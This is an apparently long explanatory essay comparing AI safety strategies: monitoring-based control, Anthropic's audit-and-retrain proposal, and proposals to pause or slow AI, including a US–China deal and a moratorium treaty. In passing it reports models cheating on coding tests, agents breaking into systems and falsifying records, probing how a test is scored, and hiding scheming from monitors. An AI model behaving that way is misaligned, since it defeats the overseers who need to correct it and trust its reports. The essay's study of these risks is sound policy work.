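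AI companies first work out which ability a model would need to cause a given danger, then test new models for that ability. They use forecasts of when a model will reach the dangerous level of ability to determine how soon their safeguards must be ready. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, limiting access and protecting the weights.

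Developers have two layers of defense against misalignment. First, they try to train a model with the right goals, using AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Second, in case this fails, they treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They restrict what it can reach, keep logs, and have a monitor that is cheap to run check everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one. The second layer is useful because a company can add it without knowing whether the first has worked.

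The approach leaves out some slow research that Shah and colleagues still consider worth funding. Their examples are agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason), the science of why deep learning works, and mathematical proofs about how AI systems behave. They defend their selection as suitable for a frontier AI company's main safety programme. This is reasonable for one company but would be a bad policy for the whole field, because universities and public funders would have to support the slow work and might copy the companies' priorities instead.

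Shah and colleagues also warn that premature safeguards and regulations often backfire. They cite research finding that airline deregulation in the United States brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For most risks, they prefer to release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then correct them. They make an exception for severe harm, because society cannot wait for it to happen before responding.

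Hasty rules can be especially harmful if they require a specific method. A law that required companies to monitor models' written reasoning would have seemed sensible in 2025, but it could stop improving safety if models no longer reasoned in readable language. It might also discourage companies from paying for something better. A rule that required companies to show they could detect and stop dangerous behaviour would leave the choice of method open. Brundage's post cites a suggestion by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, that governments should regulate in steps they can reverse. An expiry date is a simple way to do this, if someone reviews the rule before it lapses.

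No single company can make the approach succeed. If one developer protects its model against misuse and another does not, an attacker can use the less secure one.

### Audit, correct and try again

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that nobody will solve alignment in time, or at least that nobody will know they have. It proposes making alignment mistakes easy to catch and fix, since developers cannot yet avoid them.

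The developer trains a model with existing methods and audits it several times during training. In some audits it examines the computations inside the model, and in others it tries to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, which might be a badly designed reward or a batch of poor training data. It then rewinds training to a point before the problem began, changes the process and tries again. Once the audits reveal no more problems, the developer starts using the model but keeps monitoring it, and returns to training if a serious warning appears.

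Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale when it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partially corrected the problem before release.

The proposal and Google DeepMind's plan use many of the same tools, but Anthropic puts more weight on what happens after a test fails. Anthropic's approach also gives up more because, as the essay acknowledges, it largely abandons highly confident, principled arguments for safety, at least for the first systems with the abilities of human experts. The essay predicts that those systems will help with the research needed for stronger ones.

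The proposal depends on whether audits can detect dangerous misalignment. In 2025, Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring case of such misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 make that record less reassuring, because the company's audits had not prepared it for misalignment that serious. The incidents suggest that a developer should not relax its other safeguards just because an audit finds no problems. They do not refute the proposal, which allows some problems to surface only after deployment, as long as someone catches them before the harm is irreversible.

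Retraining and retesting a model until it passes can also create false confidence. Suppose a developer has two independent tests, each of which misses a misaligned model one time in five. A misaligned model then has a 4% chance of passing both. If the developer keeps retraining and every new version is also misaligned, there is about a 56% chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts, leaving the developer with a dangerous model that has passed every test. With six equally good independent tests, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Anthropic therefore wants at least half a dozen different methods, though the calculation fails if they tend to miss the same models.

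Training can make this worse. Hobbhahn warns that punishing a model whenever it schemes may teach it to hide its scheming. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model against its own monitor. For a similar reason, Anthropic tries to fix causes rather than symptoms. It also proposes that researchers who know every test should deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past those tests. If they succeed, the tests are inadequate, but failure is only weak evidence of safety.

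Some warnings will also be ambiguous. It can take time to find out whether a model made an innocent mistake or revealed a goal its developers did not intend. Each correction may mean discarding a large part of an expensive training run. Anthropic concedes that how thoroughly a developer should investigate depends partly on whether its competitors are taking greater risks, and that the plan can work only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. A company a few months ahead of its rivals may have time for one or two corrections, but if it needs ten, it will have to slow down, and its rivals may have to as well.

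## Would slowing AI development let safety research catch up?

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed some of their work for a few weeks in 2026. A delay long enough to change whether safety methods or dangerous systems come first is a much larger request, and the case for it needs four premises:

1. At the present pace, safety methods will not be ready before harmful deployment.
2. Safety research continues during the delay.
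3. The delay holds, meaning that it lasts as long as it needs to and covers the developers who matter.
4. Its costs are smaller than the risk it removes.

### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

For years, people who feared an AI catastrophe hardly discussed slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people around her were willing to try designing a perfectly good superintelligence but thought persuading others not to build a bad one was too ambitious. She wanted them to judge both ideas by the same standard. She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but thought the first guess should be that it "probably" was.

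Grace also disputed the idea that nobody can stop a valuable technology. She listed nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering among the technologies that societies have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Many of these slowdowns needed no world government, because different countries reached similar views about what was acceptable. Her idea of slowing AI covers a broad range of measures, including cutting funding, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting one kind of work until people are confident it is safe.

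Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The letter assumed that safety work would continue. It called on developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and on researchers to make existing systems safer and easier to understand.

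Six months was too short for all this, as the Future of Life Institute more or less admitted. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the government measures the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer", and that a pause could help build political will for them. More than 30,000 people signed the letter (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024), but the companies went on to train more powerful models.

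The institute's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, has a condition instead of a time limit. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its publication on 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

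Ending a ban when a condition is met suits the argument better than ending it on a set date, because the delay is meant to wait for safety methods. But scientists would first have to agree on what counts as evidence that an unbuilt system is safe, and they have not. Someone would also have to decide which scientists count and how many of them make a consensus. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, no safety method can work, so the condition would never be met and the ban would be permanent.

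### What four more years would achieve

In the earlier invented example, harmful deployment is due in 2, 6 or 15 years (with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40% respectively), and safety methods need 4 or 9 years of research, with equal probability. The table shows the probability that the methods are ready before harmful deployment, with and without a four-year delay.

| Harmful deployment due in | Date after the delay | Ready first with no delay | Ready first if research continues at full speed | Ready first if research stops during the delay |
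|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 years | 10 years | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 15 years | 19 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases together | | 57.5% | 87.5% | 57.5% |

If safety research continues at full speed during a four-year delay, the chance that safety methods are ready in time rises from 57.5% to 87.5%. If the research stops too, the methods and the danger both arrive four years later, and the chance stays at 57.5%.

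Reality would probably fall somewhere in between. If safety research runs at a fraction f of its normal speed during a delay of D years, the methods are ready in time when

t + fD > m,

where t is the original number of years until harmful deployment and m is the number of years of research the methods need. In the example, a four-year delay achieves nothing if research runs at half speed or less. Somewhat above half speed, the chance of being ready is 70%, and above three-quarters speed it is the full 87.5%.

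On these numbers, a conditional delay would do better than a fixed four-year delay, which fails one time in eight. Governments would stop development only when a dangerous system is about to come into use, and allow it again as soon as the safety methods are ready. In 57.5% of cases they would never need to act. With research at full speed, the delay would average about 1.7 years across all cases. However, this approach requires people to recognise both moments correctly and to maintain the delay for as long as seven years, or fourteen if research runs at half speed.

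### Does safety research need stronger models?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would badly harm safety research. She wrote that researchers make progress by watching a model misbehave, trying a correction and checking the result. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". She added that plausible but false theories might become widely accepted because researchers would have no new systems to test them on.

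Belrose's evidence came from the years before GPT-3's release in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She thinks this work taught them very little about aligning powerful AI and spread some misleading ideas.

The comparison shows that researchers need capable models, but not that they need ever more capable ones. They had no strong language models before 2020, whereas during a pause they would still have all the existing ones.

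Belrose's objection was also much stronger in 2023 than now. Tom Davidson, who has written about when a limited amount of pausing would be most useful, thinks a pause soon after GPT-4's release would have achieved roughly nothing useful. In a pause at the end of 2026, researchers would have plenty of misbehaviour to study, including by models that have broken into another company's systems and tried to falsify the records.

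Safety researchers also have a backlog of work on older models. One reader discussing *How to think about slowing AI*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out that leading interpretability research still studied models no larger than GPT-2. The more recent study by Chen and colleagues is better evidence that small models are useful, because the methods their AI agents developed on small models also helped somewhat larger ones, although the step to superintelligence would be far bigger.

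Some problems appear only in stronger models. Researchers who had stopped before GPT-6 Astra, for example, could not have discovered that its reasoning is harder to monitor. A pause gives researchers time to solve known problems, but they eventually have to build a slightly stronger system to find the next ones. This favours several shorter pauses, with careful increases in capability between them, over one long pause followed by a large increase.

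Belrose also doubted the first premise, that safety methods will be late. Developers can read and alter every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training calculates how to change each number to improve the model's performance, so she expects it to remove a secret murder plot that does nothing to improve the model's score. Some readers replied that a model might learn to behave well in training and still behave badly elsewhere, and that researchers had no reliable way to tell. Her argument also doesn't cover bad behaviour that improves a score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, and training can easily encourage that kind of behaviour.

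The speed of research during a slowdown depends heavily on the rules. Belrose expected governments to make safety researchers apply for permission for work that might also make AI more capable, and thought this would slow them down a lot. But a slowdown could also make research faster than it is today. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes how hard it is to investigate AI companies from outside. METR had to justify its questions in advance, and the companies could redact what they told it. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers.

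The AI Futures Project has proposed a US–China deal under which researchers everywhere could see almost all frontier AI research. The METR employee thinks this would greatly speed up safety research, but admits that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets. In the invented example, if safety research ran at more than 1.75 times its normal speed during a four-year delay, the methods would be ready first in every case.

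### Would AI progress jump afterwards?

Computer chips would probably keep improving during a pause. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a government lifted its restrictions all at once after a pause, companies could train much more powerful models almost immediately. People call this unused capacity a hardware overhang.

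Belrose considers this especially dangerous because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, which leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. At the rate of chip improvement she gives, the same money buys about 15% more computing power after six months and roughly three times as much after four years. Her objection is therefore weak against the pause proposed in the 2023 letter but serious against a ban lasting decades.

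AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction on training to cause rapid progress later. The restriction must end suddenly, whether because governments reverse it or because developers evade it, and progress must be able to catch up to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. In the example, if rapid progress after the four-year delay cancelled a year and a half of the delay, the chance of being ready would be 70% instead of 87.5%. If it cancelled two years, the whole gain would disappear.

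Even if AI development fully caught up after a slowdown, dangerous systems would arrive no earlier than they would have without one. The extra danger would come from the faster progress, which would leave developers fewer intermediate models to learn from. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that a slowdown can postpone powerful AI and still shorten the final period before it arrives, when he thinks time is most valuable.

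Governments could avoid a sudden jump in AI progress when a pause ends by raising a limit on training runs a little each year, or by restricting chips as well as training. Belrose accepts that a gradual end would help, but doubts that governments would manage one, since pressure to lift the pause would grow as other countries caught up. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) recommends measures that governments can adjust as evidence comes in, and that take developers slowly through the range of abilities where safety work does the most good. A law that ends all restrictions on a single date would not adjust to evidence and would let developers move through that range quickly.

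### Would less careful developers gain ground?

Belrose expected a realistic pause to cover only some Western countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would then work for companies elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Stein-Perlman thinks that a careful company should not slow down alone well before the dangerous period, because it would fall behind and less careful companies would build the systems that matter.

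The type of restriction also affects who gains. Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI crunch time* gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above a certain size. This stops the leaders while everyone else catches up, whereas making computing power more expensive slows all companies by about the same amount.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute answered that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The first answer does not help a company acting alone in 2026, because its American rivals may be only a few months behind. Whether the second holds depends on how dangerous the system is, and Grace uses a simple game to explain why.

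Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds and nothing goes wrong, that player takes ten units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which building is always the better choice. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. The average results, with player A's first, are:

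| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A and B should each wait if the other waits and build if the other builds, so it is stable for both to wait or for both to build.

Changing the numbers shows what a delay needs. Let p be the probability of destruction and E the loss it causes. If the other player waits, building is worthwhile only when

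p < 9 / (E + 10).

With Grace's loss of ten units, the limit is 45%. If destruction means a loss of 100 units, which seems more reasonable for human extinction, the limit falls to about 8%. But if the other player is already building, then building is the better choice at any probability of destruction below 90%, however large the loss E is, because the danger exists either way.

Higher stakes therefore make it easier to keep an agreement that both sides can check, but do much less to justify stopping alone. One weakness of the game is that a second builder adds no danger. In a more detailed model, Grace let each player's safety work partly protect the other. She found a case in which a player should put everything into safety even though the opponent was racing and the risk of catastrophe was only 7%. She doubts either model is very good, but they show that a dangerous technology and a determined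 rival are not enough to make racing the right choice.

An agreement may also become harder to verify over time. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training currently needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it fairly visible, though this could change. As chips improve, smaller groups will be able to train dangerous models, and enforcement may have to become more intrusive. Belrose fears that a worldwide pause would need institutions so powerful that it could lead to permanent tyranny. That is a better argument against an indefinite pause than against one of a few years, because inspectors can concentrate on large data centres as long as dangerous training still needs them.

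Some supporters see a national pause as a stopgap that would lead to an international one. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose objected that they could not assume this and should ask whether a national pause would still be worth having if no international one followed. On Grace's numbers, a national pause alone would often not be worth having.

### The benefits people would wait for

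More advanced AI might cure diseases and help people live much longer. If it arrives later, some people alive today will die before they can benefit. Some opponents of a slowdown also believe that AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it adds. Grace lists both arguments.

She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a type of bacteria, from the 1970s until the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She uses this as evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology, but it is equally good evidence that they can do so for too long.

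How much people would lose depends on what the delay covers. The 2023 letter would have left existing systems in use and allowed most AI research to continue. According to Hardin, leading supporters of the 2025 statement want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Under either proposal, people would keep the benefits of current AI but have to wait for whatever only a stronger general system could provide. Supporters tend to assume this is not much. Yuval Noah Harari, who signed both documents, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", but that is hard to know before anyone has tried to solve the same problems without it.

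A successful delay would mostly postpone AI's benefits, whereas extinction would end them. But someone with a fatal disease may die before a cure delayed by five years arrives. This is a reason to make a delay no longer than safety research needs, and to give researchers the access and money to finish quickly.

### Should a limited delay come early or late?

Many people who want to slow AI development at some point think it is too soon to do so. Stein-Perlman uses "crunch time" for the period shortly before someone deploys a system that could cause an existential catastrophe. By then, researchers would have models that closely resemble the dangerous one, AI could do more of the safety research, and governments might take the risk more seriously. In 2023, he thought it would be great if the leading companies slowed down together during crunch time, but bad if they did so immediately, because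 they would use up the lead they would need later.

Delaying AI development later, when AI can speed up safety research, could bring a large gain. In the invented example, a one-year delay with research at its normal speed makes no difference in any of the cases. If that year came late and AI made safety research more than three times as fast, the chance of being ready would rise to 87.5%, the same as with a four-year delay at normal speed. This gain depends on AI doing trustworthy research. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be least trustworthy on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. A late delay would also leave little time to find the mistakes.

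Grace returned to the subject in mid-2026 with *AI pause the case for ASAP*. She argued that governments cannot stop development exactly when a pause becomes necessary, that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that waiting until everyone is sure would mean starting much too late. She also thought that managing one pause would make the next easier, since a major obstacle is the belief that pausing is impossible.

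Dickens (2026) argues that pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing as soon as possible. The closer AI comes to doing everything people can do, the more money companies would lose by stopping. A small group might also be able to use it to continue the research in secret. However, politics could make a pause easier if AI has taken many people's jobs by then and voters want governments to stop it.

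Grace's readers were divided over whether practice at pausing would help. One pointed to the pandemic, which taught governments a lot but also left organised opposition to many of the measures they had used. Another thought an early pause was about as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it. Davidson similarly worries that people will be less willing to pause again if they see nothing useful come of the first attempt. Other readers argued that the US government's recent restrictions on new models showed it could act quickly when it wanted to.

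Part of this disagreement comes from treating lead time and political support as the same thing. A company that uses up a three-month lead this year will not have it next year. But Stein-Perlman thinks a policy to slow dangerous AI usually makes similar policies more likely in future. If he is right, a company acting alone should save its lead for later, while governments that can reach an agreement covering all the main developers have much less reason to wait.

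Governments also have to prepare early if they want to be able to halt AI development later. Barnett and Scher call the laws, institutions and technical tools needed for a worldwide halt an "Off Switch", and want countries to build it before they agree on when to use it. Having it would be useful even to people who think a pause now would be a mistake. International negotiations often take years, so starting them in crunch time would probably be too late.

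A pause may also become politically possible only after a frightening event. After the attack on Hugging Face, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) said that a pause or slowdown seemed "pretty likely". But nobody can count on another warning that is serious enough to persuade governments and mild enough to recover from. Governments could instead decide in advance which test results would trigger a halt and what developers would have to show before it ended. Because audits can miss serious problems, the trigger would need to be set well below the level of ability that people consider dangerous.

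## How long a delay do the main proposals ask for, and what would each require?

Proposed delays to AI development range from a few months to several decades. A company that leads its rivals can delay for a few months on its own. A ten-year delay would require the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres, and a much longer one would probably require restrictions on research as well. The length of a delay therefore determines how much governments must agree on and how they will check compliance.

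### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes how much time different levels of political will might provide. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely, and developers have about ten years to invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses up its lead of two to nine months. Plan D assumes companies and governments do very little, so a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world with almost no dedicated safety effort, where the priority is to create some political will.

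Shorter delays allow less safety work. In Plan C, the company hurries to hand that work over to AI systems, and Greenblatt expects the result to be "janky". In Plan D, the team gets whatever useful research it can out of the models and prepares for a handover that is at least plausibly safe.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and the difference between them reflects more than the extra time, because a world willing to cooperate for ten years would probably be more careful in other ways too.

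He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, after accounting for how likely each plan is. An example shows how that can make sense. On his figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points. If Plan D had a 40% chance of happening (an invented figure), safety work that cut the risk under Plan D by two points would lower the overall risk by 0.8 points.

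In Plan C, the time available for safety research depends on how far ahead the company is, not on how long the research takes, so the lead may run out before researchers finish.

### A US–China deal until 2040

The most detailed proposal for a delay of about ten years is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how intervention by the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends this course but doesn't predict it. According to a Lawfare podcast, its authors call the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might unfold. This can reveal a missing step, but a coherent story is not evidence that governments would behave that way.

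Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor who speaks only for himself, describes a scenario in which American leaders make only good decisions but China has to act in its own interest. It argues that China might well agree to the deal, because it has many of the same worries about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can start by licensing every new sale and sending inspectors to the factories. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, then move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can monitor.

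The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one or two years to develop. In the story, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, so a government that wanted to be able to pause research then would have to start funding the equipment by about 2027.

After the stop, companies train new models under a limit on capability, which the two countries raise together. Development halts again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are roughly as capable as the most brilliant people. These systems could do a huge amount of alignment research. According to the scenario, people could still contain them in sealed and closely watched data centres even if they were not fully aligned, but this would not work for superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten gives this stage about ten years. In the scenario, though, the halt starts in the mid-2030s and superintelligence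 arrives in 2040, so the halt seems to last closer to five years.

The plan therefore relies on alignment research done by AI, but it gives people several years to look for mistakes, compared with a few months for a company in Greenblatt's Plan C.

The inspectors would also have to monitor economic growth, as well as chips. The plan forecasts that these systems would make economies grow extremely fast. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US economy would grow about nine times as much as China's over ten years, and China might fear for its security. The two countries would therefore confine this growth to special zones that both could monitor. The plan also includes a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This is among the most speculative parts of the plan, and the case for a delay doesn't depend on it.

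### Making the research public

The deal's rule that almost all frontier AI research must be public covers algorithms, code and experimental results. Model weights would remain secret, to keep them out of hidden data centres. Companies would do their research in data centres that can send out only about one megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent out. That rate allows about 32 terabytes a year, so the limit alone would protect a very large model much better than a small one.

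One reason for the rule is that governments would otherwise have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. If the research is public, academics and rival companies can look for mistakes in a safety case. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy any improvement at once.

Secret projects could copy them too. The authors guess, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under their rule, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside the data centres with no outside contact. They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. This is reasonable for a delay of about ten years, but harder to defend for longer delays, which give secret projects more time to use what they have copied.

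### Why about a decade?

Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". He and his coauthors have several reasons for not wanting it to take much longer.

Agreements break down, some much sooner than others. The START treaties on nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. To give a thirty-year agreement the same 60% chance, governments would have to cut the annual risk to about 1.7%.

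The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, so a country that cheated as much as possible might keep 1.5% for a secret project. It calculates that such a project would need somewhat more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

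Better chips and algorithms would also make the deal harder to verify over time, until a university department had enough equipment to train a dangerous system. Preventing this entirely might require slowing economic progress in general or imposing controls that look authoritarian.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander adds a reason to limit the delay that isn't in the proposal's main text. A long delay reduces the danger from AI, but it also gives nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters more time to happen before advanced AI can help prevent them. He thinks this risk alone argues for a limit of decades, somewhat longer than the other reasons would allow.

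Not all of these arguments support a limit of ten years. The argument about hidden chips gives the shortest limit, but its estimate is among the least certain, and the others could allow two or three decades. They all concern how long the world could safely sustain a slowdown, and none shows that alignment research would be finished by 2040.

### Objections to AI 2040

Tom Davidson objects that the plan piles up "dry tinder", because it lets countries build many more data centres while barring them from using the chips for dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, they could quickly switch the chips to that research, and the race would resume with far more computing power than before.

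Under the proposal, called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", the chips would not outlast the deal. In its scenario, China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal ends, each country's rival can threaten to seize the data centres, so each country destroys its own chips first. The plan is ingenious, but it requires both governments to place extremely valuable property where the other could reach it, and to destroy that property in the middle of a crisis.

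Limiting the supply of chips would be simpler and, according to *Plan A*, easier to enforce. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who spent months working on the scenario says he prefers this version and thinks it could allow a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases. Algorithms would continue to improve, but heavy restrictions on chips would slow that progress.

Another reader thinks that even this would fail, because researchers might discover an algorithm that needs very little computing power. He wants the law to stop them from sharing such discoveries with anyone who lacks security clearance. One author replied that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, though he was open to stricter rules if there were enough political will and a way to limit the harm. Another problem is that both governments would know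 about the algorithm, so each could run it in secret and neither could verify that the other wasn't doing so.

Some readers want to stop for more than 25 years. One suggested using the time to make people more intelligent so that they could better solve alignment. The author answered that doing this for most of the population would take at least two generations and was very unlikely even within 60 years. If he is right, a 25-year halt would be too short for that, and its supporters need to explain what else people would do with the time.

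In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo gave something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% even if it did. These figures imply a chance of about 4–17% that governments try the plan and avoid a catastrophe.

### A halt with no fixed end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt to last as long as safety research needs. Barnett and Scher describe a halt that could begin as an emergency response, continue as a pause of months or years, and then become a moratorium lasting "years, decades, or centuries".

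If the United States had a large enough lead, it could begin by pausing alone and use the time to negotiate with other countries. Barnett and Scher point out that the sacrifice would help convince others that the United States was serious. But governments would have to build the institutions for a long moratorium during the short pause, and the lead might disappear before they had finished.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the long moratorium. The United States and China would lead it, and nearly every other country would eventually have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another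 country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty limits the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised AI for purposes such as self-driving cars.

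Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because methods of checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update a chip's software. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

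The treaty also bans research that would lead to more capable general AI, which is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues consider research bans normally a bad idea, but they think a long halt would fail without one. They cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If a dangerous system needs N chips now and nobody monitors groups of n chips or fewer, the time until someone could train the system without being noticed is

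t = ln(N / n) / ln(g),

where g is the factor by which algorithms reduce the number of chips needed each year. Suppose that N is 100,000, which is an invented figure, and n is 16. With g = 3, monitoring fails after about eight years. If restrictions on research cut g to 1.3, it works for about 33 years.

A government that wants a halt of decades therefore has to slow algorithmic research a great deal. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, encourage whistleblowers, and check that developers of permitted models used only approved methods. But a sudden discovery could make monitoring fail much earlier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

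### Is five years too short?

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want one that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments could end a long halt early if researchers succeeded, but they might not be able to extend a short one. This is another reason to end the halt when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date. It is a weaker argument for the whole treaty, because countries would have to accept its inspections and research bans from the start, even if five years turned out to be enough.

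Before lifting the halt, governments might require alignment researchers to have a years-long record of solving problems and to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They might also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. It isn't clear how researchers could build such a record without access to more capable models. One of the main advantages of AI 2040 is that it lets developers build those models gradually.

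Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI systems to solve alignment, because systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to do it, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy. AI 2040 holds that people could control systems at the level of top human experts and get useful research from them. Whether to halt now or in the 2030s depends largely on which view is right.

The length of a delay also depends on how long an agreement can last. AI 2040 includes a complete halt as an alternative, and recommends it to people who trust the agreement to hold and see little safety benefit in stronger models. It says that even a well-run halt could collapse within about ten years. One supporter of AI 2040's approach says that similar agreements often broke down in wargames his group ran. Wargames are useful for finding weaknesses, but how often an agreement collapses in them depends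 on the players and the rules, so they cannot show how long a real one would last.

The treaty would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and people would miss some benefits of more advanced AI. A government could also abuse its power to monitor computing and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

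The treaty's proponents say that the political will for it does not exist. They propose to start with measures that build confidence between countries and make AI development more open, then add restrictions as support grows. AI 2040 would need many of the same early measures, so some people who have debated the two proposals think governments can choose between them later.

### An extra year or two

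Amodei asked for much less time, "an extra year or two", in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries.

A one-year delay is nearly nine times as long as the six-week minimum Anthropic set in November for delaying its next model. American companies lead by only a few months, so none could wait a year alone without falling behind. They might agree to slow down together, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the six-month American lead, a Chinese company could then overtake them all. An extra year therefore probably requires either China's agreement or measures that stop Chinese developers from catching up, such as tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft of models.

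Greenblatt's Plan B has the same problem. The US government could secure one to three years only if the American lead were much longer than six months or the government could extend it.

A delay of a year or two could still be useful if it came late, once AI systems could do the accelerated safety research that Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan relies on.

Governments could also use the time. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. But institutions that slow would struggle to finish much in two years, less time than it typically takes to develop an international technical standard.

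### What evidence supports each length?

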